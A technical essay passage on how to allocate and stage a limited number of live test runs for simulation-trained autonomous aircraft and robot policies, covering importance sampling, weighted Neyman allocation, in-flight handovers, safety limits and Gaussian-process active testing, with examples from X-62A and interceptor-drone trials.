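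Armed forces already use search of this kind to pick field tests. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) describes the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which varies obstacles, currents and mission details in simulation. It searches for boundaries where a small change in the scenario produces a large change in behaviour. In one example, moving an obstacle by a hundredth of a unit determines whether the mission ends in a collision or is aborted. The tool clusters the behaviours and recommends a few scenarios on either side of each boundary. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* reports that naval test facilities use the tool, and that testers validated the resulting field tests on a real vehicle at Keyport. The Department of Defense lists the tool among its recommended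 resources and says that these boundary regions can show where real-world tests are most needed.

The naval tool favours scenarios with uncertain outcomes, as does the allocation formula below. But the tool's search criterion does not account for how often the vehicle would meet a scenario in use, so it gives a boundary that the vehicle reaches once in a million missions as much weight as one it reaches every day.

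Importance sampling estimates how probable failure is. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) distinguishes this from falsification, which looks for individual failures. The team simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then corrects for this by weighting each run by P/q, where P is the true probability of the run's conditions and q is the probability with which the team sampled them.

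Suppose the aircraft meets strong gusts at the start of one run in 1,000, and the team simulates them in 200 runs out of 1,000. Each gusty run has a weight of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005. If 60 of them fail, the estimated probability that a run has strong gusts and fails is 60 × 0.005/1,000 = 0.0003. Ordinary simulation would need about 200,000 runs to produce 60 such failures.

The estimate becomes unreliable when q is much too small for some condition. If the team samples a condition at a hundredth of its true frequency, a single failure there counts as 100 and can dominate the estimate. If q is zero, the team never samples the condition. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to rank scenarios by risk, then mixes the model's choices with a fraction ε of draws from the original distribution. No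 weight can then exceed 1/ε, which is 10 if ε is 0.1. This limit applies when the team makes one choice per run. If the team alters the disturbance at every step, the weight is the product of all the steps' ratios, and 1,000 ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000.

### Dividing the 40 live runs

The simplest plan is to draw the live runs at random from the operational profile. This is unbiased on average, but small samples can vary widely. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations of robot policies usually have fewer than 15 trials per task, and that a small random sample can by chance land mostly in easy or mostly in hard conditions. For the aircraft, 40 random runs would miss the target-lost group with probability 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.67, and the negative-g group with probability 0.20.

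The team can avoid this by deciding beforehand how many live runs each group gets. Write pᵢ for the share of group i, sᵢ for its success rate and nᵢ for its number of live runs. The average success rate is Σ pᵢsᵢ. A single run in the group, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, has the standard deviation

σᵢ = √(sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)),

which is largest when success and failure are equally likely, and zero when the outcome is certain. If the team estimates each success rate from that group's live runs and treats the shares as known, the variance of the estimated average is

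Σ (pᵢσᵢ)²/nᵢ.

One more run in group i lowers the variance by (pᵢσᵢ)²/[nᵢ(nᵢ + 1)]. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) show in *TS-Neyman* that the team gets the best whole-number plan for any total number of runs by giving every group one run, then placing each further run where it lowers the variance most. Apart from rounding, this matches classical Neyman allocation, which gives each group runs in proportion to its share times its standard deviation.

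This plan treats all failures alike. A failure in level pursuit wastes a minute, but one near the stall may destroy the aircraft, and an aircraft that has lost its target may end up following the wrong vehicle. To account for this, the team can give each group a weight wᵢ for how serious a failure there is compared with the other groups. The team should then estimate the expected loss per run, Σ pᵢwᵢ(1 − sᵢ), and divide the runs in proportion to pᵢwᵢσᵢ. The real standard deviations σᵢ are unknown before live testing, so the team uses the simulated ones.

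| Group | Share of runs | Simulated success | Standard deviation | Consequence weight | Live runs, unweighted | Live runs, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level pursuit | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.218 | 1 | 18 | 9 |
| Hard turns | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.357 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| Near stall | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.458 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| Negative-g descent | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.490 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Target lost | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.490 | 10 | 1 | 3 |

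For the near-stall group, the unweighted product is 0.10 × 0.458 = 0.0458. The five products add up to 0.290, so the group gets 40 × 0.0458/0.290 = 6.3 runs, which rounds to 6. With the weight of 5, its product is 0.229 out of a total of 0.596, and it gets 15 runs.

The simulator predicts an average success rate of 0.88 and an expected loss of 0.36 per run. If the simulated rates and shares are right, the plans compare as follows.

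| Plan | Standard error of average success | Standard error of expected loss | Failed live runs to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 random runs, plain average | 0.051 | 0.206 | 5 |
| Share × standard deviation | 0.046 | 0.126 | 6 |
| Share × standard deviation × consequence weight | 0.059 | 0.094 | 10 |

The formula helps only a little for average success. The unweighted plan is as precise as about 50 random runs, and the weighted plan is worse than random sampling. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports similarly modest measured gains. Equal or proportional allocation across groups reduced mean squared error to about 91% of that of random sampling, and allocation by estimated variance reduced it to 83.7%. The gain is larger for expected loss, where the weighted plan is as precise as about 190 random runs. The team therefore has to decide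 whether the campaign is meant to estimate average success or expected loss before it divides the runs.

The last column of the table shows that the team should expect about ten failed live runs under the weighted plan instead of five, because the plan puts more runs where failures are likely. Some of these failures may damage the aircraft. When runs differ in cost, Morikawa and colleagues divide each group's product by the square root of the cost of one run in that group. If a near-stall run costs four times as much as the others, because of repairs and recovery crews, the number of near-stall runs relative to the other groups falls by half.

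The team can also use the formula to decide whether a rare failure found by the guided search is worth a live run. In the gust example, the share is 0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.458. The formula would assign one run in 40 to strong gusts only if a failure there counted about 33 times as much as one in level pursuit. If it counted for less, the team would do better to study the failure in simulation or test the gust response on its own.

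Simulated standard deviations are fairly safe guesses for the harder groups, because σ stays between 0.4 and 0.5 for any success rate from 0.2 to 0.8. They are less safe where the simulator predicts near-certain success. If it predicts 0.99 and the real rate is 0.85, the group gets little more than a quarter of the runs it should, relative to the other groups. The team can guard against this by capping simulated success rates at 0.95.

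Guesses from a handful of live runs can be even worse. If a group near the stall gets two pilot runs, both would succeed about half the time. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the group would get no more runs. In one experiment by Morikawa and colleagues on rated internet comments, rules that relied on such small pilots sometimes had errors more than ten times larger than those of the best possible plan.

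### Disputed weights, wrong shares and other policies

Consequence weights are judgements, but they affect the plan much less than they affect the reported expected loss. If the team had used weights of 1, 1, 3, 3 and 5, roughly half the original values for the three risky groups, the groups would get 12, 8, 13, 5 and 2 runs. If the original weights were right, this division would raise the standard error of the expected loss only from 0.094 to 0.098. The lower weights would, however, reduce the expected loss itself from 0.36 to 0.24. For this reason, people outside the development team should set the weights before the first live run, and the final report should give the unweighted success rate of each group.

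Data can replace some of this judgement. In *Sim2Act*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a method that learns to give more weight to situations where the simulator's predictions are furthest from recorded outcomes. They tested it on supply-chain data, where records of real outcomes are plentiful. A team with 40 live runs starts without such records, and prediction errors don't measure how much worse it is to crash an aircraft than to lose sight of a vehicle.

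A more serious objection is that the simulated shares may be wrong. Software testers have long had the same problem with operational profiles. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) warns that the best test plan for one profile may be quite bad for another, and proposes plans that do reasonably well over a range of profiles.

Wrong shares can do more harm in the estimate than in the plan. Suppose the real aircraft comes near the stall in 20% of runs instead of 10%, with level pursuit down to 50%. The weighted plan would then have a standard error of 0.137, against 0.127 for the best plan with the correct shares, so the team would lose little by using it. But if the team also used the simulated shares to compute the expected loss, it would get about 0.36 instead of the true 0.50. That error is larger than the standard error, and more runs divided in the same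 way would not remove it. The estimate therefore needs shares corrected for the difference between simulated and real visits, even if the plan does not.

If a group's share is zero, the formula gives it no live runs, whatever its weight. The team should therefore reserve some live runs for states that the policy avoids in the simulator. For a similar reason, Ross and Bagnell took half of each round's data from outside the policy's own visits. The reserve can be smaller than half, because the team needs it only to detect serious trouble, not to refit the whole simulator.

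To choose states for the reserve, the team can run the frozen policy in several altered simulators, with weaker thrust, stronger wind or slower controls, and list the groups that appear there but not in the original simulator. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) applies a similar idea to software, giving additional tests to the parts of the operational profile that are most sensitive to change. For the aircraft, the altered simulators might produce steep dives or flight just above the trees. The policy will not usually reach these states by itself, so another controller has to bring the aircraft into them and then hand over control.

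If ten reserve runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Ten runs will probably reveal large simulator errors in steep dives, but not small ones. The average success rate should exclude the reserve runs, because their states were chosen for being unlikely.

Choosing test points from one policy's states also makes its results hard to compare with those of the next policy. If a retrained version avoids hard turns and spends more time near the stall, its 40 runs will cover a different mix of states. Even within the same group of states, the two versions may face different situations because they reach it differently. A higher success rate near the stall could mean that the new version recovers better, or only that it gets there at a greater height.

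A short common matrix restores some of the benefit of a fixed test matrix. The team might choose five starting conditions that matter for any version, such as a vehicle turning sharply under the aircraft in a crosswind, and fly each version twice from each. With ten more runs for the reserve, the campaign grows from 40 live runs to 60. Ten runs per version can reveal only large differences in success rate. If the new version succeeds in nine and the old in six, two equally good policies would differ by at least that much by chance about 30% of the time. The team will learn more from continuous measures, such as the average distance to the vehicle or the lowest airspeed, which can differ clearly even when both versions succeed.

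## Turning chosen states into live runs

The weighted plan calls for 15 runs near the stall, but a team cannot reset a real aircraft to that state as it would a simulator. The state may last only a second in the middle of a manoeuvre, and it includes the positions of the control surfaces, the engine speed and the contents of the policy's memory. The team can repeat the starting conditions of simulated runs that reached the state, have a safety pilot fly the aircraft there and hand control to the policy, or fly the real aircraft against a simulated opponent that draws it there. Most campaigns will need a mixture of these methods.

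### Repeating the starting conditions

The simplest method is to draw at random from the logged simulated runs that entered the group, set up the same starting conditions live, and let the policy fly. If the policy reaches the group, it does so with its own history, as it would in use. But it may not reach it. Write q for the chance that a run from given starting conditions enters the group. For starts drawn from the operational profile, the overall chance is the average, E[q]. Drawing from runs that entered the group favours starts with a high q, which raises the chance to

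E[q²] / E[q].

For the near-stall group, E[q] is 0.10. If one start in eight leads there 80% of the time and the others never do, using only those starts raises the chance to 0.8, and the team needs about 19 live runs to get 15 near the stall. If every start leads there 10% of the time because the outcome depends on a random gust, choosing among starts doesn't help, and the team needs about 150 runs. The team can tell which case applies by simulating each start several times with new random seeds.

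*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes an early live trial of this method. Fremont and colleagues first simulated a self-driving car turning right while a pedestrian stepped into the road, hesitated and walked on. The cases varied in how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe, meaning that the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The team took seven cases to a Californian test track: two unsafe, three marginally safe and two comfortably safe. They made 23 runs of these cases with a real car and a dummy on a motorised platform.

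In the cases that were unsafe in simulation, five of the eight live runs were unsafe (62.5%), and in one of them the car hit the dummy. In the cases that were safe in simulation, 14 of the 15 live runs were safe (93.3%). The exception was a marginal case, in which the car came within 1.94 metres instead of the simulated 5.85. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time, so the simulator helped somewhat in finding dangerous cases. The rates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of about 24% to 91% for the unsafe cases and 68% to nearly 100% for the safe ones. Repeats of one case also resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger. The driving software dated from January 2019, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. But *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey from October, warns that failures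 found in simulation may transfer only partly to the real vehicle.

The track equipment also limited which cases the team could test. Fremont and colleagues first wanted the dummy to start moving when the car came within a set distance. The platform could not do that, and judging the distance by eye was too inaccurate, so they defined the cases by a time delay instead and started the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown. They skipped some simulated failures with long delays because these were harder to stage. Before running simulations, a team should therefore define starting conditions in terms its equipment can reproduce. If it can't stage part of a group, it should state that in the test report.

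### Handing over in flight

A safety pilot can take the aircraft to states that the policy seldom reaches from any start, including the reserve states that it avoids altogether. This works well for steady conditions, such as a level turn, but less well for brief ones. Suppose the aircraft stalls at 15 metres per second, so the near-stall group covers speeds from 15 to 16.5. If the pilot aims for the middle of that range and the handover speed varies with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, only 55% of handovers fall inside the group, and 23% happen below the stall speed. A better method is to hand over at 18 metres per second, with the nose high and the speed falling, and let the policy fly into the group.

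The tolerances for a handover should cover rates of change as well as values, because an aircraft flying at 16 metres per second and slowing down is in a different state from one speeding up. To set them, the team can vary the handover state in simulation and measure how much the success rate changes. With 15 live runs and a success rate of 70%, the standard error is about 0.12. A tolerance is therefore harmless if it shifts simulated success by 0.03, but far too wide if it shifts it by 0.3.

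The policy's memory is harder to match. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes a policy trained to fly a small aircraft into a hostile drone using one camera. Detection software draws a box around the drone in each image. A Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements with a running prediction, turns the boxes into an estimate of the drone's position and motion. The policy receives this estimate and the aircraft's own state as three snapshots, half a second apart. For the first half-second after handover, two of the three snapshots date from when the pilot was flying, and the oldest still does until a full second has passed.

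An early version of the policy also received the time since the engagement began. In training, this time started from zero in every episode. In flight, the controller ran continuously and the pilot only switched its authority on and off, so the time grew far beyond any value in training and the policy behaved unpredictably. The final version does not use this input. Early test flights also supplied sensor data 10 to 20 times a second, although the policy had trained on data supplied 40 to 50 times a second. Van Hamersveld and colleagues list matching the two rates as one of their key insights.

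A team can clear the policy's memory at handover, as at the start of an episode. Or it can run the policy in the background during the pilot's approach, with its commands disconnected, so that the memory fills with real observations. Neither method reproduces the history the policy would have if it had flown there itself. The team can measure how much this matters by programming a simple pilot into the simulator and having it hand over to the policy. If the policy succeeds in 70% of near-stall runs when it reaches that state by itself and 68% after a simulated handover, live handovers are a fair substitute. If the second figure is 50%, the handovers pose a different problem from the one the policy will face in use, and the team should go back to repeating starting conditions.

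### Flying against a simulated opponent

Many demanding states depend on what an opponent or target does. A simulated opponent or target can appear anywhere, repeat the same moves exactly and survive a collision. For the aircraft that follows a vehicle, the team could draw an artificial vehicle into the camera image and make it double back under the aircraft, forcing the aircraft to slow down and turn tightly. The team could produce the target-lost group by deleting the vehicle from the image for three seconds.

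Van Hamersveld and colleagues used virtual targets because a real drone was difficult to keep in view and because they could not tell whether a failed attempt was due to the policy or the detection software. They calculated where a target at chosen coordinates would appear in the image and fed the resulting box to the filter. The aircraft flew through a stationary virtual target in five of six attempts. Against a moving one, it came within 3 metres in four of eight attempts and missed in two, and the team aborted the other two because the aircraft was steering away. The policy achieved these results even though a programming error had made turning about twice as hard in training as it should have been. The team did not notice the error until after the flights. Because of it, a log of visited states from that simulator would have been unreliable for banked flight.

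These flights also took the policy into states it had not met in training. Simulated episodes ended when the aircraft came within 3 metres of the target, or when it narrowly missed and began to move away, so logs of those runs could not have contained the seconds after a hit. In three of the six stationary engagements, the policy stayed in control after flying through the virtual target. The target was then behind it, and it turned hard to bring the target back into view.

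Any rule that ends an episode hides later states in this way. Van Hamersveld and colleagues also ended episodes when the target had been out of view for more than four seconds, though a real aircraft would keep flying then too. In a live run, a test team can switch the policy off when the simulator would have ended the episode. If the aircraft will fly past that point in actual use, the team should lengthen the simulated episodes before dividing up the live runs.

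Another advantage of a simulated opponent is that any difference between simulation and flight must come from the real part of the system. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a real quadcopter chased a simulated one around a room 8 metres square. At time steps of 0.01 seconds, the typical position error between simulation and flight was 9 millimetres horizontally and 3 millimetres vertically. These figures cover the quadcopter's motion but not errors in sensing, because ceiling cameras and a computer on the ground supplied all the policy's inputs.

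Sensing errors appeared when van Hamersveld and colleagues moved on to a real drone. In the first of six engagements, the camera locked onto a bird or another aircraft and the policy chased it. Training had not simulated this kind of mistake. They counted three of the six engagements as interceptions. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared such mixtures of real and simulated parts with pure simulation and fully real driving on a small-scale car, and also identified conditions under which failures in one kind of test did not carry over to another. A team that flies most of its runs against a simulated opponent should therefore repeat some of them, from the same starts, against a real one.

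### Have Remy and the later X-62A flights

The US Air Force has used simulated opponents on the X-62A since at least December 2022, when learned policies flew the aircraft against them in 12 flights, according to The Aviationist (2026). In 2025, it used a simulated missile in the Have Remy project. Students at its Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, on policies that would evade the missile.

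Participants told the magazine Aerospace America that Lockheed Martin developed dozens of policies and ran them through simplified missile scenarios with randomised conditions, hoping that the real aircraft's behaviour would fall within the range they had trained on. The best policies moved up from low-fidelity to medium- and high-fidelity simulators. In the high-fidelity simulator, students sat in a cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to see in the air. At least five policies reached the final phase, which consisted of about half a dozen flights in the autumn.

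On each flight, a crew of two took off by hand, chose a scenario and a policy on a tablet, and gave the policy control. The run ended when the aircraft dodged the missile, the missile hit, or the policy exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took over and either landed or set up the next run. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points in total, around 17 per flight.

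The policies mostly flew as the crews expected, for example by rolling upside down and pulling, or by weaving. However, one policy turned left by banking right and pushing the stick forward, where a pilot would normally bank left and pull back. The negative g lifted the crew out of their seats, and the turn ended in a dive. None of the accounts mentions whether the simulated runs contained this manoeuvre. If they did, a log with a threshold on vertical load would have revealed it before the flight.

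They also only partly explain how the project chose its test points. According to Lockheed Martin, the students defined a missile-evasion scenario that required manoeuvres at the limits of the aircraft's flight envelope, and the crews selected scenarios from the tablet. There is no mention of how often the policies visited different states in simulation, or of any rule for dividing the runs among them. Have Remy is therefore good evidence that a crew can quickly set up many live runs with a simulated threat, but not a known case of choosing those runs from the states a policy visited.

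Lockheed Martin reported "robust sim-to-real transfer", and the students gave feedback on software that checked how well the policies reproduced their simulated performance in flight. Neither the company nor the Air Force has published that software's output, the evasion rates in simulation and in flight, the number of test points per policy, or the number of runs that ended at a safety limit. The participants told Aerospace America that evading every missile was not the aim, since some scenarios made escape impossible. A bare evasion rate is therefore hard to trust, but that does not justify withholding a comparison of simulated and live results in the same scenarios. Engineers also updated the policies' software almost overnight between batches of flights, according to Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*, so the 100 test points were not all flown with the same versions of the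 policies.

The X-62A has since intercepted a live T-38 training jet 27 times in eight flights, with a policy that used data from an infrared sensor on the aircraft. Lockheed Martin announced the results in August 2026 in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept*. The flights took place in April, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). The AI also locked onto the target by itself, which human operators had done for it in dogfight tests in 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

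The live target added real sensor data, but the aircraft made only three or four intercepts per flight, compared with Have Remy's 17 test points. A second crewed jet has to fly back into position before each attempt, but this may not explain the whole drop because the two projects differed in other ways too. Lockheed Martin described the intercepts as successful but did not give the number of attempts or the success rate in simulation, so outsiders cannot calculate a live success rate or compare it with a prediction.

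More aircraft are becoming available for such tests. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced in July that a policy was flying an F-16, one of a group of ordinary fleet aircraft converted for the purpose.

### Safety limits that end a run early

Near the stall, a safety limit may end a run just before the part the team wanted to see. The X-62A monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, a trade publication. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot credits this system with keeping every test flight no riskier than normal F-16 flying. It also lets teams fly an updated policy within hours without new safety problems, an official told the Air Force Research Laboratory. Teams can therefore seldom remove the limits.

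The rules of a particular test can also impose limits. In the dogfights against a crewed F-16, the pilots were to break off below 10,000 feet or within 1,000 feet of the other aircraft, according to *Autonomy for the World* by Shield AI, a company that supplied policies for them. The interceptor pilots likewise took over to avoid a collision, so nobody knows how close the aircraft would have come. From video images, van Hamersveld and colleagues estimated distances of 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres for the three successful engagements. They think the aircraft came closer than these estimates in the last two, but an interception in their simulator required coming within 3 metres, so the live and simulated success rates do not measure the same thing.

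The team should apply its safety limits to the simulated log before flying. Suppose the safety pilot takes over whenever the airspeed falls to within 5% of the stall, and 400 of the 1,000 logged near-stall runs reach that limit. About six of the 15 live runs would then end early. If seven of the others succeed and two fail, the success rate without the limit could be anywhere from 47%, if all six would have failed, to 87%, if all six would have recovered. Dropping the six runs would give 78%, which is misleading because those runs came closest to the stall. Flying more runs under the same limit would not remove this uncertainty, because about 40% of them would also end early.

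Flying higher can make a looser limit acceptable. The team can set an artificial ground at 10,000 feet and let the policy manoeuvre just above it. But the air there is about a quarter thinner than at sea level, so the wing stalls at a true airspeed about 16% higher. The matching simulated runs must therefore use the same altitude.

A safety system can also correct the policy's commands gradually instead of disconnecting it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that continually predicts whether a fixed backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, would keep the aircraft within its limits. While the predicted margin is large, the original commands pass through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the system mixes in more of the backup commands, until they fully replace the original ones. The system kept the X-62A within its limits in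 all 14 test scenarios over five flights, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. A human was flying in all of these tests, so they do not show how a learned policy would react to having its commands altered. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April 2026 the Air Force also used the X-62A to test rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users.

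Blending lets a run continue where a hard limit would end it, but the aircraft no longer does exactly what the policy commanded. The team therefore has to log the blending weight at every step. A recovery with a weight of 0.6 is poor evidence that the policy could have recovered alone. If the aircraft will carry the same blending system in service, the team should test the policy and that system together, and include the system in the simulator.

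### Recording runs that miss their intended state

Some live runs will not reach the state the team planned for. The team can repeat a run that began outside its tolerances because the pilot handed over too fast or the target started late. If the run began within its tolerances and the policy then went somewhere else, the result is valid and must be counted. Repeating such runs until one reaches the near-stall group would discard evidence that the policy visits different states in live flight than in simulation. Someone should compare the starting state with the tolerances before looking at how the run ended, so that the outcome doesn't influence the decision to repeat it.

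These misses can be informative. Suppose the team picks starts from which 80% of simulated runs come near the stall, but only six of 15 live runs do. If the simulator were right, six or fewer would come near the stall in less than one in 1,000 such campaigns. The team would then have good reason to doubt the simulator's estimates of how often runs approach the stall, whatever the six runs showed about recovery.

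For each run, the team should record the planned and actual starting states, the groups the aircraft entered, the outcome, and who or what ended the run. It should count the run in the most demanding group the aircraft entered, as it did with the simulated runs, but also record the group it was targeting. Any later estimate of average performance has to allow for the fact that the team chose the starting states deliberately.

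Once the team has recorded the actual starting state, it can simulate the run again from there. Fremont and colleagues did this for four of their track runs, simulating each five times. They measured the worst deviation between paths, in metres or seconds. The real car's path still differed from the simulated ones by 5 to 11, while the simulated paths differed from each other by only 1 to 4. Setup errors therefore did not explain the whole difference between simulator and track.

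They could do this for only four of the 23 runs because the others lacked accurate position logs. Van Hamersveld and colleagues similarly could not explain why the interceptor turned away from one stationary target, because they had not recorded the filter's estimates on that flight, and the real drone's log became corrupted 17 seconds after launch. Eight people needed half a day to set up the car track and another half-day for about 25 runs, so it is worth spending a few minutes checking the log after each run, while the equipment is still in place.

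## Choosing the next live run from the results so far

The team can choose some of its 40 live runs after seeing the results of earlier ones. For the aircraft, it might first fly 20 runs, divided among the state groups by the weighted plan, and fit a surrogate model to the live results. It then uses the model to score how useful a run would be at each test point it could stage next, flies the point with the highest score, adds the result to the data and refits the model. It repeats this until it has no runs left. Ordinary confidence intervals assume that earlier results did not influence the choice of later runs, so the final estimate has to account for how the runs were chosen.

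The surrogate needs each test point as a short list of numbers, such as the airspeed margin above the stall, the bank angle and the time since the vehicle was last in view. If a run missed its planned state, the team should enter the state it actually reached. A graded result is more informative than a bare success or failure. In one of the robot tasks that Liao and colleagues studied, moving towards a pot's lid earned 0.5 points, lifting the lid earned 2, and dropping a block into the pot earned the full 6. The team could score the aircraft's runs from 0 to 10.

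### Predicting the score at an untried point

A common surrogate is the Gaussian process, which treats the scores at any set of test points as jointly normal, with a correlation that falls as the points get further apart. Liao and colleagues used the covariance

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²/ℓᵢ²),

where s² is the variance of the score before any testing and xᵢ is the i-th number describing the test point. Each length-scale ℓᵢ is the change in that number that cuts the correlation to 37%. The fitting software chooses the values that make the results so far most probable. A short length-scale for bank angle and a long one for altitude would mean that performance depends more on bank than on altitude.

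After runs at points X with scores y, the predicted score at a new point x and the variance of that prediction are

μ(x) = m + k(x, X) [K + σₙ²I]⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + σₙ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x).

Here m is the score the team expected before testing, K holds the covariances among the tested points, σₙ² is the variance between repeat runs at the same point, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose m is 6, s² is 4, σₙ² is 1, and the only run so far scored 3. At the tested point, the surrogate predicts 3.6 with a variance of 0.8. At a point with a correlation of 0.8 with the tested one, it predicts 4.1 with a variance of 1.95. Far from the tested point, the prediction is still 6 and the variance is still 4.

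The scores y appear in the first formula but not the second, so the surrogate's uncertainty depends directly on where the team has flown. The results of those runs affect it only through the fitted length-scales and noise.

### Three rules for scoring candidates

The simplest rule is to fly the candidate with the greatest uncertainty, σ²(x). This is quick to compute, but *Output-Weighted Optimal Sampling for Bayesian Experimental Design and Uncertainty Quantification* (Blanchard and Sapsis, 2020) notes that this rule favours the edges of the permitted range, which are often furthest from any data.

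Another rule is to choose the candidate that would most reduce the average variance over all the points the team cares about. If σ²(x′ | x) is the variance at x′ after one more run at x, the score is

A(x) = ∫ [σ²(x′) − σ²(x′ | x)] p(x′) dx′ = ∫ cov(x, x′)² p(x′) dx′ / [σ²(x) + σₙ²],

where cov(x, x′) is the covariance that remains after the runs so far, and p is a reference distribution that determines how much each point counts. A candidate scores highly if its result would also improve predictions at many other points that count.

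The last rule chooses the greatest information gain,

I(x) = H[y | x] − E[H[y | x, ω]],

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is, and ω stands for everything the surrogate has yet to learn. The gain is high when several versions of the surrogate fit the data well but make sharp, conflicting predictions at x. For a Gaussian process with known length-scales and constant noise, it equals ½ ln[1 + σ²(x)/σₙ²], so it ranks candidates exactly as the first rule does.

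This form of information gain does not account for which test points matter. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) give an example in which ever more distant observations provide unlimited information about the surrogate, while the information about the region of interest shrinks to zero. In an experiment on a simple synthetic problem, giving the rule more candidates to choose from made predictions worse because the larger pools contained more obscure inputs. They instead propose measuring the information gained about the outcome at a point drawn from a target distribution.

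### Aiming the score at the states the policy visits

Liao and colleagues use a uniform reference distribution, which *Active Learning for Gaussian Process Regression Under Self-Induced Boltzmann Weights* (Qing, Moss and Sachs, 2026) describes as the most common choice. This counts every configuration equally, however often the policy would reach it. Blanchard and Sapsis also cover a version that weights each point by its probability in use. To focus a campaign on one policy, the team can set p(x′) proportional to d(x′)w(x′), the visited-state distribution times the consequence weight. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth, 2026) gives general support for including the weight by showing that each loss function leads to its own best rule for choosing data.

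A simulated log makes this calculation easy. The team draws a few thousand states from it, multiplies cov(x, x′)² at each state by the consequence weight, and averages the results. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that the target points need not be testable, so the team can draw reference states from the whole log and restrict only the candidates to states it can stage safely.

Suppose that after the first batch the surrogate's variance is 0.3 in level pursuit, 1.0 in hard turns, 1.5 near the stall and 4.0 in steep dives, which the policy never enters in simulation. The noise variance is 1, and results in neighbouring groups are moderately correlated. With one candidate from each group, the scores are as follows. (The negative-g and target-lost groups are left out for brevity.)

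| Candidate | Information gain | Fall in variance, uniform reference | Fall, weighted by visits | Fall, weighted by visits and consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level pursuit | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Hard turn | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Near stall | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Steep dive | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The steep dive ranks first under both information gain and the uniform reference. Weighting by visits puts a hard turn first, and adding the consequence weights puts the near-stall group first. The steep dive keeps a small score because its result would provide a little information about flight near the stall. Steep dives still need the runs that the team reserved for states the policy avoids in simulation.

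These scores favour an accurate prediction at every state that matters. If the team only wants the expected loss, it can score each candidate by adding up the weighted covariances before squaring them, which gives [∫ cov(x, x′)d(x′)w(x′) dx′]² / [σ²(x) + σₙ²]. In this example, the near-stall candidate still ranks first.

Weighting by frequency alone can miss rare extremes. Blanchard and Sapsis tested it on a simulated oscillator whose largest responses came from improbable inputs. After 60 choices, the selected inputs were still in the probable centre and had missed the extremes. They did better by dividing each input's probability by the probability density of its predicted output, which gives more weight to inputs with unusual predictions. Consequence weights also raise the priority of rare states, but only those already recognised as dangerous. Blanchard and Sapsis's method updates the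 priorities from live results, so the team could use it alongside consequence weights.

The simulated visits may also be wrong. Qing and colleagues distinguish rules that assume a known target distribution from robust rules that assume only that the target lies within some set of distributions. The team's situation falls between these two cases. The team can compute the scores using visits from the original simulator, the altered simulators and the live runs so far, and favour a candidate that scores well with all of them.

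### Replaying 2,331 robot trials

Liao and colleagues provide the best evidence that such rules save live runs. They fine-tuned a general-purpose robot policy for three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They varied the object's position on a grid, the table height and the camera position, and tested every combination the arm could reach. This took 2,331 real trials of about a minute each, or 39 hours.

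They then replayed the recorded trials as if they could run only 100 per task. Each replay began with 30 random trials, and a scoring rule chose the rest. They fitted a surrogate to these trials and, for comparison, to 100 random ones. The scoring rules typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials to match the best accuracy that random testing achieved. On a measure that also rewards realistic error ranges, the rules needed 50 to 65 fewer. Results from the scoring rules also varied less between replays, which matters to a team that will run its campaign only once.

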